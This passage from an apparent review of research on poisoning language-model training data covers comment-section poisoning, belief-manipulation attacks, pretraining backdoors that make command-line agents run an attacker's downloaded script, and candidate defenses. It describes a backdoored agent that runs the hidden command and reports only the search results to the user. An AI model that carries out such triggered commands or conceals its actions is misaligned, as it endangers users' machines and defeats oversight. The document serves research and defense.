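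Everything after the initial count of pages was a simulation. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and only confirmed on private test sites that a comment shows up in the extracted text. The estimate therefore doesn't account for spam filters, moderators, or the possibility that the crawler doesn't return after the comment appears. It also provides little information about the effect of removing duplicates. A deduplication step made no difference in their test, but the developers of *Olmo 3* compared pages across 104 crawls and kept only the most recent of any near-identical copies. If a moderator deletes a comment and the crawler then revisits the page, the comment could disappear from the dataset too. The 0.13% is best read as an upper-end estimate for one crawl and one set of filters, though even a much lower figure would leave a very large number of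 pages open to poisoning.

The researchers used the same method to rule out advertising as another route, since advertisers can also put text on pages they don't own. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages. In the saved pages, 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames whose contents do not become part of the page's text. None of the text the researchers could extract came from an advertiser.

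### Belief manipulation, tested again

Graf and colleagues also partially replicated Zhang's belief-manipulation attack to check whether text like their comments would affect a model. They used three of Zhang's product and company comparisons, such as Boeing versus Airbus, and trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. As in the original, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers. They repeated the same 40 questions and answers many times in each model's training data and tested the model on 20 new ones.

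Before post-training, the attack worked at every size. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it raised the preference for the attacker's choice by 19 to 21 points over an unpoisoned model. At lower rates the effect was smaller but grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2 at a rate of 0.001%. That looks like greater vulnerability in larger models, but larger models also trained on more data, so the same rate gave them more poison. Arranging some of the results by the amount of poison makes this clearer:

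| Model size | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 points |

Similar amounts of poison had similar effects in models that differed elevenfold in size and training data. This comparison is not in the paper, but it is some evidence that, at least before post-training, the amount of poison needed to plant a preference stays constant as models and their training data grow, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

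Post-training, which consisted only of SFT on chat and safety data from the Olmo 3 project, removed most of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the remaining shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the 709-million-parameter model and 2.6 in the largest. Those figures are for poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, the format Zhang's team used. Poison without user and assistant labels, which would look more natural in a comment section, was just as effective before post-training. Afterward, it left a shift of 9.0 points in the smallest model but effectively none in the two largest (0.1 and −0.3).

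This result is weaker than that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters after both SFT and DPO. The newer post-training data may be better at overriding them. With three comparisons and 20 test questions for each, differences of a point or two could also be noise. But the decline with size appears for all three forms of poison, whereas in *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted better in larger models. This difference may be because a planted preference has no trigger to conceal it, so ordinary training on helpful answers can weaken it. The largest model here was small by current standards, and nobody has yet tested whether the decline continues at the sizes companies deploy.

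## October 2026: Poisoned agents and possible defenses

All of the pretraining attacks so far changed what a model writes. An agent can do more damage because software runs the commands the agent writes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent run an attacker's code, a question that Souly and colleagues had left open. Yiming Zhang of Anthropic co-advised the paper with Javier Rando and Matthew Jagielski, and Carlini is also a co-author.

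### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. That is at least the Chinchilla-optimal amount for every model size. In the main tests, the poisoning rate was 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 short documents.

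Post-training used only clean data. It began with SFT on about 135,000 examples, half of them on using a computer's command line, plus 15,000 safety examples. Next came DPO on about 9,400 pairs, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with automatically checked answers. The resulting agents had limited ability. They wrote one command per task, and the largest poisoned model matched the reference command exactly on only 11.5% of test requests, compared with 11.9% for the unpoisoned model, so this test did not reveal the poisoning.

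The backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the model only has to memorize one command to let the attacker do many different things on the user's machine.

The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitate conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much like the poison in Zhang's 2024 experiment. Declarations are ordinary-looking technical texts that state the rule linking the trigger to the command, as if it were normal procedure. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user's own request might include.

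### How often the attack worked

The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, ran each prompt 32 times, and counted it as a success if at least one of the 32 outputs contained the attacker's command. They argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Their argument is reasonable, but this measure makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is, so the table also gives the single-attempt rates from the paper's appendix. All figures are for declarations at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, after all post-training. They are averages of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in parentheses.

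| Trigger | Model size | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
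| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The largest agent wrote the attacker's command about half the time with the ordinary-text trigger, which would be a serious vulnerability in a real product. With the rare string, it did so in 1.8% of single attempts, mostly on the same few prompts. Over repeated attempts, it wrote the command at least once on 10.5% of prompts. That share would have been roughly 40% if every prompt were equally susceptible.

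The researchers tested the triggers on different tasks, so the triggers alone do not explain the difference between them. The ordinary-text prompts were requests to set up machines or software, in one published example with a remote script, so the attacker's command was already close to a natural answer. The rare-string prompts were requests for unrelated chores, such as checking files, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything.

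The control tests show that the poison caused the behavior. Models trained without poison never wrote the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models never wrote it in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests, and wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. But Hu and colleagues report no equivalent test for the ordinary-text trigger, such as the same setup requests with another company's name in the path. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the name and how much on the type of request. If the type of request matters a lot, the backdoor is less precise than it appears, and a developer would be more likely to find it in testing.

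Demonstrations worked much less well. In the largest model they reached 3.2% with the ordinary-text trigger and 0.0% with the rare string, even when a single hit in 32 attempts counted as success. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later chat training easily overwrites, while declarations teach something more like a fact, which the model can apply in formats it has never seen. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Greater variety may explain part of the difference, since the declarations came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in 20.

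### Lower poisoning rates

The researchers also tested lower poisoning rates with the rare string in the largest model, training one model per rate. Success on the 32-attempt measure was 20.0% at 0.1% poisoning, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). They attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to noise.

They conclude that the backdoor persists even at 0.0005%, and this agent never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But the result is better described as a faint trace of the backdoor than as a working attack. The 1.4% rate is about 14 prompts out of 1,000, and the single-attempt rate was 0.07%. Some of the more heavily poisoned agents reached 1.0% on the 32-attempt measure without the trigger.

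The attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, although 250 were enough for Souly's gibberish backdoor. These documents were much shorter than Souly's, but the attack also failed almost completely with 2,500 of them, which contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents do. An agentic backdoor apparently needs far more poison than a gibberish backdoor.

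It is unclear whether that larger amount stays constant as models grow. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack reached 20.8% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. If only the number of documents mattered, the attack should have worked at least as well on the larger model. These are single runs, and other results varied widely between runs, but they are a reason to doubt that larger models are always easier to poison.

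### Why the two 2026 studies disagree about size

At the 0.1% rate, Hu's attack worked better in larger models, and plainly stated rules worked better than imitated conversations. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reported nearly the opposite three months earlier. The effect that remained after SFT shrank as models grew, and in models with 260 million parameters or more, poison without user and assistant labels left the weakest effect. (In the two smallest models it left the strongest.) The experiments differ in almost every respect:

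| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Preferring one product or company, no trigger | Writing a command after a trigger |
| Poison | 40 questions and answers per comparison, repeated many times | About 500,000 varied documents |
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Training tokens | About 40 per parameter | 100 billion at every size |
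| Post-training | SFT on chat and safety data | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, largely on command-line tasks |
| Measure | Which of two prepared answers is more probable | Whether any of 32 outputs contains the command |

The disagreement about plain text is mostly a matter of wording. Graf's plain version was the same questions and answers without the labels, while Hu's declarations stated a rule. Neither study tested the other's kind of text.

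The disagreement about size is harder to explain. One hypothesis, the same as for *Sleeper Agents*, is that ordinary chat training can weaken a planted preference but does not include the trigger that would bring out a backdoor. Another is that a model learns particular wordings from 40 repeated answers but a general rule from varied documents, and that larger models learn such a rule better.

The studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues compared the effect before and after SFT. Hu's team could not make that comparison properly, because their models had not yet learned the chat format when pretraining ended. With the ordinary-text trigger, success in the largest model averaged 30.2% before SFT, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs. It rose to 92.0% after SFT, so clean training made the backdoor work more often instead of removing it. DPO and reinforcement learning then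 changed little at any size. The average went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one, and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest. The larger models ended up with stronger backdoors, but they may have learned them better in the first place. To settle this, someone would have to plant both behaviors in the same models and give them the same post-training.

### Keeping poison out of the data

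The simplest defenses address the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described in 2023. A dataset's maintainer can record a checksum for each image, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that anyone who downloads the image can reject it if it has changed. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain, but not one who altered the file before the maintainer recorded the checksum. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in an unpredictable order, or leaving out recent edits until volunteers have had time to check them. The delay would have to be well over an hour because volunteers take that long to revert some edits. Checksums and these changes to copying Wikipedia don't protect training data from the rest of the web.

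Checksums are part of data provenance, but even perfect provenance does not show that content is harmless. A developer may be able to prove that a page came from a respectable site on a certain date and has not changed since, but if an attacker had left a poisoned comment there the day before, the data would still contain it. Provenance is more useful for deciding how far to trust a source, and for finding related text once someone has discovered an attack.

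Graf and colleagues proposed several defenses along these lines but tested none of them:

- Developers could remove comments when extracting text from web pages, or filter them separately. This would close the route that Graf's team studied, at the cost of some useful discussion, but would not affect pages that an attacker owns.
- They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. That would reduce an attacker's share of the data, which may not be enough against a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents.
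- They could compare crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier. Most new comments are innocent, so this would flag a lot of harmless text.

Website operators could also require accounts, limit how fast people can post, or moderate more strictly. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages where the researchers found comments, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect.

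Content filters are harder to assess. A filter that removed 90% of the poison would turn a 0.1% attack into a 0.01% attack, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments on agents, success fell from 20.0% to 0.8% between those two levels. These results suggest that a filter could protect agents without catching nearly all of the poison. Hu and colleagues argue that it would need to, because so little is enough, which is a fair concern about gibberish backdoors. They also argue that declarations give filters little to detect, but a developer could search for repetition, since each of the 500,000 documents contained essentially the same command with the same web address. Nobody has tested this, because Hu's team, like Zhang's in 2024, added the poison to text that had already been filtered.

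Researchers have tested synthetic rewriting as a defense, in which a language model paraphrases web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues created poison based on each of the four attacks from 2024, inserted each type into about 250 to 300 web documents, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the documents paragraph by paragraph. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, so an attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents for 250 to survive. The repetition used for context extraction survived in 1.0%. In the jailbreaking documents, the unsafe answers survived 70.0% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, which would break most of the links between trigger and answer. Claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, as expected, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

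Rewriting looks promising against strange-looking poison but weak against persuasion, though the researchers checked only the rewritten text and did not train models on it. Hu's declarations may fall in between, because a paraphrase would probably drop the rare string but might keep a file path and a command as useful technical details.

### Training on clean data

Souly and colleagues tested whether more clean pretraining removes a backdoor. They planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia until it worked almost every time, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three settings, the researchers drew no conclusion about what makes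 a backdoor last. Developers can't tell from these results how much clean training would be enough.

Ordinary post-training is even less dependable for removing backdoors. As with *Sleeper Agents*, there is no backdoored behavior to correct if the trigger never appears, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't tell whether the post-training prompts will trigger it. The developer could try to detect the backdoor in the finished model, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls that inherently challenging.

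All of this assumes that the post-training data is clean, which Hu and colleagues justify by noting that companies usually curate such data privately. That may be true of the largest developers, but Hu and colleagues trained their own agents on public datasets, and developers who can't afford to commission private data will probably do the same. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report from November 2026, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to the same kind of attack on coding agents.

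In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared in material the agent was reading. On code repositories that were not in the training data, the attack succeeded 84% to 95% of the time with one poisoned example for every two clean ones, and 33% to 63% of the time with one for every four. The fine-tuning made the models worse at ordinary coding, but a short round of reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss and left the backdoor intact. After that, the smaller model beat its original score on one of two benchmarks, which would give people a reason to download it.

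The attacker in this scenario controls all of the fine-tuning, including at most 22 steps of reinforcement learning, so the study does not show that a developer's own clean-up would fail. The results matter most for people who download models fine-tuned by strangers, and even a perfectly clean pretraining dataset would not protect them.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, since nobody can guarantee clean data. The developer or user can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, allow only approved commands, or require a person to confirm risky ones. None of these measures requires knowing the trigger or when in training the poison got in. An agent that cannot reach unknown web addresses cannot download the attacker's script, however strong the backdoor is. However,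 Hu's team did not test any of these measures on their poisoned agents. Some legitimate software is also installed through a downloaded script, so users may get into the habit of approving such commands.

The checks have to cover the commands themselves, because an agent's replies may not mention them. Syros and colleagues give an example in which the agent runs the attacker's command alongside a normal search and then reports only the search results. A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning might catch this particular backdoor, because the researchers trained their models to acknowledge the trigger there, and without that step the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time on unfamiliar repositories. Such a monitor would not help with an agent that writes the command without any visible reasoning.

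Limits on commands also don't stop a chatbot from favoring one product or repeating a planted falsehood. They would be weak against a coding agent that adds subtle security flaws to its software, because the agent is supposed to write code. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, and they leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent add such flaws.
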